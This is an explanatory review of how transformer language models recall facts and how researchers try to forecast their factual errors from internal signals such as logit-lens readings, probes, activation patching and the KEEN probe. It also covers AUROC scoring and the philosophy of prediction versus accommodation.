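# Predicting a language model's factual errors in advance from its internal mechanisms

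## How does a language model recall a fact, and how is a forecast of its errors scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions correctly and get others wrong in equally fluent prose. A model makes a factual error when a question has a checkable true answer and the model's answer does not match it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained models, have traced in some detail the steps a model takes to get from a question to a fact. If one of those steps fails when the model answers wrongly, then measuring that step on a new question should help predict an error before anyone has checked the answer.

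The fact that the Colosseum is in Rome has three parts: a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (being in a certain city) and an object (Rome). The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for looking inside such models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

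Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer carries information from one position in the text to another. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel; each head computes how much weight a position should give to itself and to every earlier position, and brings in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms the vector at one position with no access to the rest. Both sublayers add their output to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. For the vector $x_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$,

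$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the final result into contributions from single components, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as a main reason why transformers lend themselves to mechanistic study.

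Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at the end of "Colosseum" cannot contain anything about the later words "in the city of". The vector at the final "of" can draw on the whole prompt. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies this final vector by a matrix to produce one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the older model GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "Rome" has the highest probability, say 0.92, the model prints "Rome". For a longer answer, it appends the new token to the text and runs again.

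So the information that picks out Rome has to reach the last position somehow, and only attention can carry anything about the Colosseum there.

### The steps of recall

The best-known account of how this happens comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took prompts like the Colosseum one from the CounterFact dataset, ran them through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on.

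Recall begins with subject enrichment, in which early and middle layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. For the Colosseum, these might include Italy, gladiators and stone as well as Rome. In a prompt like this one, the enrichment has to be broad because the model has not yet processed the relation at that position. To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues passed the subject's vector through the output layer, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many also occurred among the less common words of Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 gave tokens such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's raw token vectors in GPT-2. The early MLPs do most of the enriching in these models. Switching off ten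 consecutive early MLP sublayers at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation travels to the last position, followed by information about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this order by blocking attention from the last position to chosen words, over a window of several layers at a time, and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered it by 35–45%, while blocking the subject's words lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers. The last position therefore already holds "in the city of" when information about the Colosseum arrives, and can act as a query.

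The last step is attribute extraction, in which attention heads in the upper layers select the requested attribute and write it into the last position. Geva and colleagues passed each attention output through the output layer and compared the top token with the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, the two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, but for only 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. The heads do select the attribute, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector and first in the attention output.

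In the other prompts outside that 68.2%, almost a third of the total, no attention output ranked the answer first, but the model still answered correctly. MLP sublayers account for some of these cases. A missing extraction event by itself is therefore weak evidence of an error.

The larger limitation is that Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, about 1,200 for each model, so their account describes successful recall, not how recall fails. Both models were also small, even for 2023.

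Later studies have tested this account on newer models, again using only correct answers, and found a more complicated picture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT family and, for the most part, in the LLaMA family, but early attention contributed more in Alibaba's Qwen models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through before the model can give the right answer. The set averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. For roughly 80% of facts they found a second, deeper set that also worked, though they could not tell whether the model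 uses it in an undisturbed run. The outline of enrichment followed by extraction still holds, but the exact location of each step varies between models, and a measurement at one fixed layer may miss recall that succeeded by another route.

### Reading and changing internal states

Several of the measurements above rely on a tool called the logit lens. The output layer normally acts only on the final vector, and the logit lens applies it to an intermediate one:

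$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output layer, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result is a score for every token, computed as if the remaining layers had added nothing. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, which uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the vector at "Tower" after layer 20 gives "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. Applying the same formula at the end of "Colosseum" would show which of the Colosseum's attributes are present in a form that the output layer can decode.

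The qualification matters because intermediate layers may store information in a different form from the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens systematically favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) shows that very common tokens also dominate early readings. An early reading may therefore omit "Rome" because of a flaw in the lens.

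A linear probe drops the requirement that a state be readable as words. It is a small classifier trained on internal vectors,

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the vector, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To forecast errors, researchers label each training question by whether the model answered it correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, for instance, take the vector after the model has processed the question and before it produces any part of the answer.

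A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with recall. For example, if questions about obscure castles produce more errors in the training set, the probe may have learned to detect castles. Barez and colleagues stress that high probe accuracy shows only that a vector contains some information, which later layers may never use. They recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, since a sufficiently flexible classifier can fit those too. By contrast, researchers choose a mechanistic signal based on an account of the model's computation in which the signal's value determines success or failure.

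To find out whether the model uses a state, researchers change or block it and see what happens to the answer. Geva and colleagues' blocked attention is one such causal intervention. Another is activation patching, which takes three runs. Lincroft and colleagues run an Eiffel Tower prompt and store the layer-20 vector at "Tower". They run the Colosseum prompt, and the model answers "Rome". Then they run the Colosseum prompt again with the stored vector in place of the original at the same layer, and the model answers "Paris". The size of the effect is

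$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ is some measure of the answer, such as the probability of "Rome". If that probability falls from 0.92 to 0.05, the effect is 0.87.

A large effect is good evidence that the state matters, but a small one is harder to interpret because the model may have other routes to the same answer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues found that restoring early attention outputs in a damaged run had a large effect on the right answer, yet disabling the attention layers where that effect was most concentrated removed only about 8% of the effect. They suspect that the information took another path. For forecasting, interventions mostly help researchers decide where to measure. They can then use a lens reading, a probe or some simpler quantity as the measurement on each new question.

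### Two simple predictors

Any internal signal should be judged against signals that are easier to compute, such as the model's confidence. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which is 0.92 in the Colosseum example. For an answer of several tokens, one can multiply their probabilities. Confidence comes straight from the output layer and is separate from the number a model prints when someone asks how sure it is.

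Subject popularity is how well known the subject is, and it can be measured without access to the model, for example by counting views of the subject's Wikipedia page. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that factual accuracy depends strongly on popularity and on how much the training data contain about a fact. A mechanistic signal could therefore forecast errors without adding any information beyond popularity. For example, a little-known amphitheatre might well get a weaker enrichment reading than the Colosseum, and the model might also answer more questions about it wrongly, but page views could have predicted those errors too.

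### Scoring the forecast

A predictor of errors gives each answer a risk score, and the usual way to grade the predictor is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Here are five invented answers to prompts of the Colosseum type, with one minus confidence as the risk score.

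| Subject | Model's answer | Correct? | Confidence | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Paris | yes | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Colosseum | Rome | yes | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Atomium | Brussels | yes | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Alhambra | Seville | no (Granada) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Wawel Castle | Warsaw | no (Kraków) | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Two errors and three correct answers make six pairs. The Wawel error has a higher risk score than all three correct answers. The Alhambra error has a higher score than the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum answers but a lower score than the Atomium answer. The error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and halving every score would leave it unchanged, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.30 means a 30% chance of error.

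AUROC is the standard measure in research on hallucination, the field's usual word for fluent false output. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 detection methods, uses it as the primary metric. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) justifies the choice by its "robustness against class imbalance", meaning that its value doesn't depend on how common errors are. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but it also means that users can't learn from AUROC how often a warning will be right.

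Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A flag catches 80% of the errors and also goes up on 10% of the correct answers. That makes 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of the 170 flags are right. Now give the same flag to a better model with only 20 errors. It catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms, and just 14% of the 114 flags are right. AUROC is 0.85 both times. In general, with an error rate $e$, a catch rate $t$ and a false-alarm rate $f$,

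$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{t\,e}{t\,e + f\,(1-e)}.$$

As models improve, $e$ shrinks, and a detector that stays equally good at ranking produces a growing proportion of false alarms.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports a test of finding the token at which a hallucination begins, where such tokens made up 2.4% of the total. The main detector reached an AUROC of 0.895, but its area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of correct flags as the threshold loosens to catch more errors, was only 0.362. Random flagging would have scored 0.024 on this second measure, so the detector had found a real signal, but a user would still face many false alarms.

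The precision–recall score also misleads when errors are common, because flagging answers at random then scores high. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tested detection methods on models that answer questions about medical images. One method had a precision–recall score of 0.73 but an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. The model had hallucinated on 76.5% of the samples, so flagging at random would have scored about 0.77 on precision–recall.

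## When does an explanation of an error become a forecast?

In the five-building example, the model got the Alhambra and Wawel Castle wrong, and one minus confidence ranked the answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Anyone who has seen the results can easily write a rule that does better. The Alhambra and Wawel are the only palace and the only castle among the five, so a rule that flags castles and palaces has an AUROC of 1. So does a rule that flags buildings outside capital cities. Neither rule required any knowledge of transformers, and it would be unwise to rely on either for the next five buildings.

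Both rules are post-hoc fits, because their inventor chose the categories by looking at the same errors the rules explain. A prediction is prospective if the person who made the rule fixed it before knowing which test answers were right. This holds even if the model answered the questions years earlier, as long as nobody used the grades to make the rule.

A post hoc explanation of an error can be true without helping to predict which answers will be wrong next. Mechanistic work on factual errors often starts with a set of wrong answers and searches for the step that failed.

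### How knowledge of the outcome gets in

The most direct way to detect failed enrichment requires the true answer. Suppose a researcher reads the vector at the end of "Alhambra" with the logit lens and notes how high "Granada" ranks. A low rank is a reasonable sign that enrichment failed. But the researcher has to know that the Alhambra is in Granada before looking up the rank, and it is then simpler to compare "Granada" with the model's answer, "Seville". The rank is therefore an answer-dependent signal. A researcher can measure an answer-blind signal without knowing the true answer to the question at hand. Confidence is answer-blind, and so is the output of KEEN, a probe that estimates from a subject's vectors how well a model will answer questions about it. Training such a probe requires true answers, but to other questions.

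Answer-dependent signals also get inflated AUROC scores. One such signal is the rank of the true object, "Granada", in the lens reading at each layer. After the last layer, the lens reading is the model's output, so the true object ranks first exactly when the model answers correctly, and AUROC is 1 by definition. In the layers just below, AUROC is close to 1. A chart in which AUROC climbs with depth may therefore show only that the lens reading is approaching the output that determines the label.

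Knowledge of the outcome also enters through the choices around a measurement: which layer to read, where to put the threshold, which categories to use. Suppose that a signal has nothing to do with errors. Its AUROC on $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct answers will still scatter around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_e+n_c+1}{12\,n_e\,n_c}}.$$

On 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the AUROC of a signal with no predictive value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.058. A researcher who tries 32 such signals, all independent, and keeps the best can expect it to score about 0.62. Neighbouring layers of a real model resemble each other, so trying all 32 layers inflates the result less than that, but researchers also try several token positions, sublayers and prompt formats, which inflates it further. They can avoid this bias by making all these choices on one set of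 questions and measuring the score on another.

Many detectors read the model's state after it has written its answer, when they can use the answer itself. For example, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists an error in which GPT-2 XL completed "Israel maintains diplomatic relations with" with "Israel". A classifier that reads the state at the second "Israel" could learn that an answer which repeats the subject is usually wrong. This detector would be useful, and its rule could be fixed in advance, but it would come too late to stop the answer. Its success would also reveal little about what happened at the subject or in the attention heads above it.

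The moment when the model prints its answer doesn't cleanly separate explanation from forecast either, because the uppermost layers already encode the next token at the last position of the prompt. Subject enrichment is necessarily measured earlier than attribute extraction, which happens close to the answer.

### Two boxes for every error

Yu and colleagues studied the questions that models get wrong, which Geva and colleagues had left out. They took fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a dataset that puts facts from Wikidata into hand-written templates. For example, the model completes "Toulouse is the twin city of" with "Paris", when Atlanta is a correct answer. They counted an answer as an error if the model's most probable capitalised token matched none of the objects that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation. They collected 6,097 errors from Llama-2-7B-chat and ran the same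 analysis on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

To find where the errors arise, they used a form of activation patching. In the original run, they recorded the internal states and the lead of the wrong object $o'$ over the true object $o$,

$$y = \log\frac{p(o')}{p(o)},$$

which is positive for an error. Then they added random noise to the first token of the subject and kept ten noise samples that reduced this lead. Finally, they repeated each noisy run with a single state from the original run put back in place. If the wrong object's lead recovers, that state helped to cause the error, and the size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect.

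Large effects turned up in two places: the lower layers at the subject, mainly in the MLPs, and the upper layers at the last token, in both attention and MLPs. Yu and colleagues then sorted each error by the difference

$$\Delta = \overline{\text{IE}}_{\text{upper layers, last token}} - \overline{\text{IE}}_{\text{lower layers, subject}}.$$

Errors with a negative value are early-site errors, which correspond to failed enrichment, and the rest are late-site errors, which correspond to failed extraction. For Llama-2, 31.9% of the errors were early-site and 68.1% were late-site.

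This rule cannot forecast an error, because it needs the true object to compute the lead. It also starts from a list of errors and has no output that means "this answer will be right". Given a correct answer, with some wrong candidate in place of $o'$, it still returns one of the two error labels.

Every error is assigned to one of the two categories, whatever its cause. One of the early-site examples from GPT-2 XL is the prompt "Korrespodent is formed in", apparently a misspelling of the Ukrainian magazine *Korrespondent*. The relation is country of origin and the true object is Ukraine, but the model outputs "April". Since "formed in April" is good English, the model may have processed the prompt as a question about a date. In that case the template caused the error, and more knowledge about the magazine would not have prevented it. An error learned from a falsehood in the training text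 would also be assigned to one of the two categories. The fact that all 6,097 errors could be classified is therefore not evidence that there are two mechanisms.

The exact shares also deserve some caution. Yu and colleagues split the network at its middle layer and the errors at a difference of zero between the two effects, but the account of recall gives no reason to choose either point. An error with two nearly equal effects gets the same label as one with a wide gap between them. They also measured the early effect at the first token of the subject, whereas Geva and colleagues measured enrichment at the last. These positions differ when a name has several tokens, as "Colosseum" does.

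### What the patching and the outward differences add

The patching goes beyond sorting because it is an experiment. It shows that the wrong object's lead depended on particular states, which reading with the lens could not establish. But on average the noise weakened the error without correcting it. The average lead fell from 11.7 to 2.3, so if the logarithms are natural, the wrong object went from roughly 120,000 times as probable as the true one to ten times. Yu and colleagues also ran the procedure only on errors, and the places they found are largely the ones that Geva and colleagues had found for correct answers, with upper-layer MLPs added. A forecast needs a quantity that differs between right and wrong answers, and the location of the causal effect seems to be much the same for both.

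The paper did compare right and wrong answers on another measurement. For each layer, it took the dot product between a module's output and the output-layer vector of the true object, as a rough gauge of how much the module contributes to the right answer. In the lower MLPs, late-site errors had values similar to those of correct answers, while early-site errors had much lower values. In the upper attention sublayers, both kinds of error had lower values than correct answers did. This is the best evidence in the paper for two different failures, because the errors were sorted by causal effects, which did not guarantee that the two groups would differ in their dot products.

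The groups also differ in ways that require less looking inside. These are the figures for Llama-2:

| Measurement | Early-site errors | Late-site errors |
|---|---|---|
| Link between subject and true object | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Link between subject and the model's wrong answer | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Share of noise samples that leave the wrong answer ahead | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty (entropy of the next-token distribution) | 4.39 | 4.17 |

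The "link" is the inner product of the two words' input vectors. Late-site errors tend to be associated hallucinations. For example, Toulouse has a strong link to Paris, and the model says "Paris" whatever the question was. Early-site answers have only a weak link to the subject. The third measurement is less independent than the others because it uses the same kind of noise run as the sorting rule, and the gap in uncertainty is small. Two of these quantities, the link to the model's own answer and the entropy, are answer-blind, which makes them possible candidates for a forecast, but the comparison leaves out correct answers and so doesn't show whether either quantity distinguishes them from errors. A correct answer can also have a strong link to the subject, as "Paris" presumably does to the Eiffel Tower.

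A diagnosis of this kind does allow one risky prediction. If late-site errors look like correct answers at the subject, then a signal that measures only enrichment can pick out the enrichment failures and has to guess about the rest. Let $s$ be the share of errors due to failed enrichment. Even a perfect enrichment signal then has an expected AUROC of only

$$s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-s) = \tfrac{1+s}{2}.$$

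For Llama-2, with a share of 31.9%, this ceiling is 0.66. An enrichment signal that scored 0.85 on Llama-2 would be useful for warning of errors, but it would also be evidence against the account. Either the shares are wrong or the signal is picking up something else, such as how well known the subject is.

Yu and colleagues also made real forecasts, using a different method. For each answer from GPT-2 XL, they estimated how much the model's internal units affected the probability of the token it had predicted, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This gave 4,800 numbers per answer, and they trained a logistic regression on them to separate errors from correct answers. They tested it with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the questions, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every fifth had been tested. Accuracy was 70.7% on ParaRel, 69.8% on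 Natural Questions (real search queries) and 60.8% on TruthfulQA (questions designed to attract common misconceptions), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier on the model's last hidden state reached 62.1%, 56.6% and 50.4%, respectively.

So the causal effects carry some information about correctness on questions outside the training set, but they beat the closest rival only narrowly. On ParaRel, integrated gradients, an older way of attributing an output to internal units, reached 69.9%, and a gap of 0.8 points without error bars means little. On Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, the closest rival was a simpler measure, each unit's activation multiplied by its gradient, and the gaps were 1.5 and 0.7 points. The larger problem is that the forecast doesn't use the two boxes. The classifier could give any of the 4,800 effects any weight in either direction, so its success doesn't show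 that it predicts errors by detecting failed enrichment or failed extraction.

### Why should a fit count for less?

Philosophers of science have argued about the difference between prediction and accommodation since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates an observation if someone built it to fit that observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later sided with Mill. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and the support credited to the successful prediction actually comes from those reasons.

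*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the most useful answer for anyone who trains probes. A theory that fits its data too closely also fits the noise, and will do badly on new data. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of the data. Penny's success is a reason to think that she has not overfitted, and we have no such reassurance about Annie. This difference matters only when we can't inspect the two theories, because otherwise we can check them for overfitting directly.

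One way to check is the Akaike score, which estimates how well a type of theory $M$ will predict new data:

$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of } M) - k,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A logistic regression with 4,800 inputs has 4,801 of them. Give it 4,801 scored answers and, unless the inputs happen to line up in some special way, it can reproduce any pattern of right and wrong, including one that came from tossing a coin. Its log-probability then approaches 0, the best possible value, and its score is about −4,801. A rule with no parameters that gives every answer a 50% chance of being wrong has a log-probability of 4,801 × log 0.5, or about −3,328, so by this measure the perfect fit is worse than guessing. The formula assumes many more data points than parameters, so these figures only illustrate the penalty. In practice researchers hold out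 questions instead, as Yu and colleagues did.

Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, point to a parallel in neural networks that the philosopher Paul Churchland described. If a network learning to tell rocks from mines by sonar has too much internal structure, it can store each training example separately and then fail on new echoes. A large probe trained on a few thousand scored answers could likewise store those examples and fail on new ones.

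A hypothesis built to accommodate data can still be well supported by that data. In Hitchcock and Sober's example, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her measurement supports this conclusion, even though she based the conclusion on it. Similarly, the claim that 31.9% of 6,097 Llama-2 errors had larger effects at the early site is well supported by the data used to calculate that figure. But it is a mistake to treat the same data as a test of the explanation behind the way the errors were sorted.

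The philosopher of science John Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, also argues that how much evidence supports a theory depends on whether the theory's defenders needed that evidence to fill in something the theory had left open. He denies that evidence counts for more because it is new. One of his examples is the wave theory of light, which does not by itself specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate the wavelength by measuring the fringes in a two-slit experiment. If the wave theory is already well supported, the fringes are evidence for that particular wavelength, but they add no support to the wave theory itself.

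His cautionary example is a creationist who responds to every fossil by adding that God put that exact pattern into the rock in 4004 BC. The general doctrine specifies none of these details, so the creationist can fill them in after each discovery and make the doctrine fit any fossil record.

The two-box rule has this structure. Its general claim is that every factual error comes from enrichment or extraction. It doesn't specify which one caused a given error, so that has to be measured for each error. By Worrall's standard, the sorting therefore supports the label on each error only if there are independent grounds for the two-step account. The dot products and the links between words do support the account, because Yu and colleagues did not need them for the sorting. Evidence of this kind can count as a test even when, as here, the researchers had already collected all the errors.

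Some strong historical cases support Worrall's position. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements, and a few years later gallium filled one of them, though its discoverer knew nothing of the prediction. Scerri and Worrall (2001) argue in *Prediction and the Periodic Table* that gallium could just as easily have been discovered six years earlier, before the table existed, and that it would be bizarre to think it would then have supported the table less.

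Worrall seems to be right about the logic. But his test requires knowing which data were needed to construct a theory, and outsiders seldom know this about a probe. A paper may report a good AUROC at layer 20 without recording how many layers the researchers tried first. This situation fits what the Encyclopedia calls weak predictivism, the view that prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, such as the absence of overfitting. Douglas and Magnus add that scientists never have the complete information that would make the sign unnecessary. A rule fixed in advance is therefore valuable because readers don't have to trust an account of choices they could not observe.

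### From weak tests to severe ones

Tests can be ranked by severity, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo relates to using the same data twice in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008). A false hypothesis would probably fail a severe test. Here the hypothesis is that a signal forecasts errors because it measures the step that goes wrong. We can judge a test by looking for other ways a signal could have passed it.

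| Test, from weakest to most severe | How a signal could pass although the account is wrong |
|---|---|
| Fit on known errors | With enough weights or categories, a rule can match any set of errors |
| Random held-out questions | The same subjects and relations occur in training, and the rule has learned which ones are hard |
| Held-out subjects or relations | A general cue, such as an obscure name, carries over to new subjects |
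| Shifted distribution, such as a new language or prompt format | The cue survives the change |
| New model | Models trained on similar text find the same questions hard |
| Rule registered before data collection | The forecast is real, but some cue other than the failed step drives it |

The difference between the second and third rows is easy to overlook. ParaRel has several templates for each relation, so one fact can appear as "The Alhambra is located in" and again as "The Alhambra can be found in". A random split may put one sentence in the training set and the other in the test set, and a probe that has only learned to recognise the Alhambra will then appear to forecast errors. Yu and colleagues describe ordinary cross-validation for their classifier and mention no grouping by subject or relation, so their 70.7% belongs in the second row. Holding out subjects keeps the same building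 from appearing in both sets. A harder test is to hold out whole relations, so that a probe trained on questions about cities has to forecast errors about, say, employers or birthplaces.

A new model is a particularly interesting test because a trained probe can't be applied to it directly. The probe's weights refer to the coordinates of one model's vectors, and another model arranges its vectors differently. A mechanistic rule can be applied to a new model if someone can state it in general terms, such as "measure how many attributes have accumulated at the end of the subject, two fifths of the way up the network." Even such a rule may need adjusting, as suggested by Choe and colleagues' finding that early attention contributes more to factual recall in Qwen models than in the GPT family. If researchers adjust the rule by looking at the new model's errors, their result belongs in the first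 row again.

Registration, unlike the other rows, leaves the questions unchanged. It puts the rule, the layer and the threshold on record so that nobody can quietly revise them. A registered forecast about familiar subjects in familiar templates can be a less severe test than an unregistered one in a new language, so the last row is the most severe only if the new questions are hard in the ways the rows above describe. Researchers usually defend registration as a way to separate confirmatory from exploratory research. Rubin (2025) points out that this distinction has no agreed formal definition and that other researchers now defend registration because it makes tests more severe. The second argument seems better here, because registration prevents researchers from improving a rule's score by trying 32 layers and reporting the best one.

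A public record of predictions also preserves the ones that fail. Mendeleev is famous for predicting gallium, scandium and germanium, but Scerri and Worrall note that many of his predictions failed, perhaps most of them. One list of nine later predictions has five successes and four failures. He also worked out atomic weights for two elements lighter than hydrogen, neither of which exists. A reader who knows only his three famous successes will overrate his method, just as a reader who sees only the mechanistic signals that worked will overrate how well such signals predict a model's errors.

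Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction, since data that a theory merely accommodates are less likely to be the result of manipulation. Someone who has published a forecast has a stake in the results. With factual questions, the danger is that this stake biases the marking. Yu and colleagues accept both "Kagawa" and "Japan" as locations of the town of Marugame. They mark "New" as an error for the headquarters of the London jeweller Asprey, though the answer might have continued as "New York" or, correctly, as "New Bond Street", where Asprey long had its shop. A marker who knows that the signal predicted an error could lean towards finding one. Whoever registers the rule should therefore register the list of acceptable answers with it, or give the marking to someone who has not seen the risk scores.

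## Does weak subject enrichment flag the questions a model will get wrong?

If failed enrichment causes errors, researchers should be able to predict some of them from the subject's name alone, since the subject's vector does not depend on the words that follow it. An experiment by Geva and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. When they replaced the enriched subject vector in the input to GPT-2's attention sublayers with one from an early layer, the share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half.

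### A score for each subject

The main test of the idea is KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), a probe that Gottesman and Geva (2024) describe in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They run the model on the prompt "This document describes [s]", where [s] is a subject such as the Alhambra. The opening words only keep the name away from the start of the prompt, where a model's vectors are atypical.

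KEEN takes the vector at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, centred three quarters of the way up the network. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25. It rescales every coordinate to run from 0 to 1 across subjects, averages the three vectors into a single vector $z$, and computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z),$$

where $\theta$ holds one weight per coordinate. The target is the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the squared gap between the predicted share and the real one. A score of 0.4 for the Alhambra means that the model should get about two in five questions about it right.

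Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each from facts in Wikidata. They trained on 65% of the subjects, used 15% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%, so KEEN could not succeed by memorising which subjects are hard. These are the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy on the test subjects:

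| Model | Wikipedia page views | Probe on last attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A correlation of 0.64 means that KEEN accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, since five questions are a small sample of what a model can recall about a subject.

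KEEN also predicts errors in longer texts. Gottesman and Geva used biographies written by the models, which an earlier project had split into single claims and checked against Wikipedia. When probes were trained on these biographies, their predictions correlated with the share of correct claims at 0.66 to 0.77. Probes trained only on the short questions still reached about 0.6, although the two datasets shared only one subject, so what KEEN measures is not specific to one type of question.

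The table exaggerates KEEN's lead over popularity, 0.60 to 0.26. A few subjects get enormous numbers of page views, so a linear correlation with the raw counts understates how much popularity matters. When Gottesman and Geva switched to a logarithmic scale with a threshold, popularity reached 0.65 on Vicuna's biographies, against 0.66 for KEEN. They report that KEEN stayed ahead in the other settings, but they give no figures. KEEN probably does add some predictive information beyond popularity, though less than the table suggests.

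### What changes when the model learns or forgets

Fine-tuning offers a better test because it leaves a subject's page views unchanged. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about a single subject, separately for each of 20 subjects, and applied the original probe to the resulting models. Accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the subject's KEEN score rose by 0.18.

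KEEN therefore tracks something inside the model, but this could still be familiarity with the name, since the extra training exposed the model to the name as well as to the facts. A useful control would be to fine-tune the model on text that repeats a name many times but gives no facts about who or what it refers to. If the KEEN score rose just as much, it would be measuring familiarity.

In the same experiment, training on one subject made the model worse at questions about other subjects, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva picked out 85 subjects with this pattern. Average accuracy on them had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They then took each subject's vectors from an intermediate layer and inserted them just before the end of the network, bypassing the layers in between. On average, accuracy returned to within 0.01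 of its original level.

So the information was still there, and the later layers were suppressing it. The recall account predicts this kind of miss, because a measure of enrichment should not detect a failure in later layers. These misses are some of the best evidence that KEEN measures what the subject's vector contains, but they also mean that anyone using it to forecast errors would get no warning of these wrong answers.

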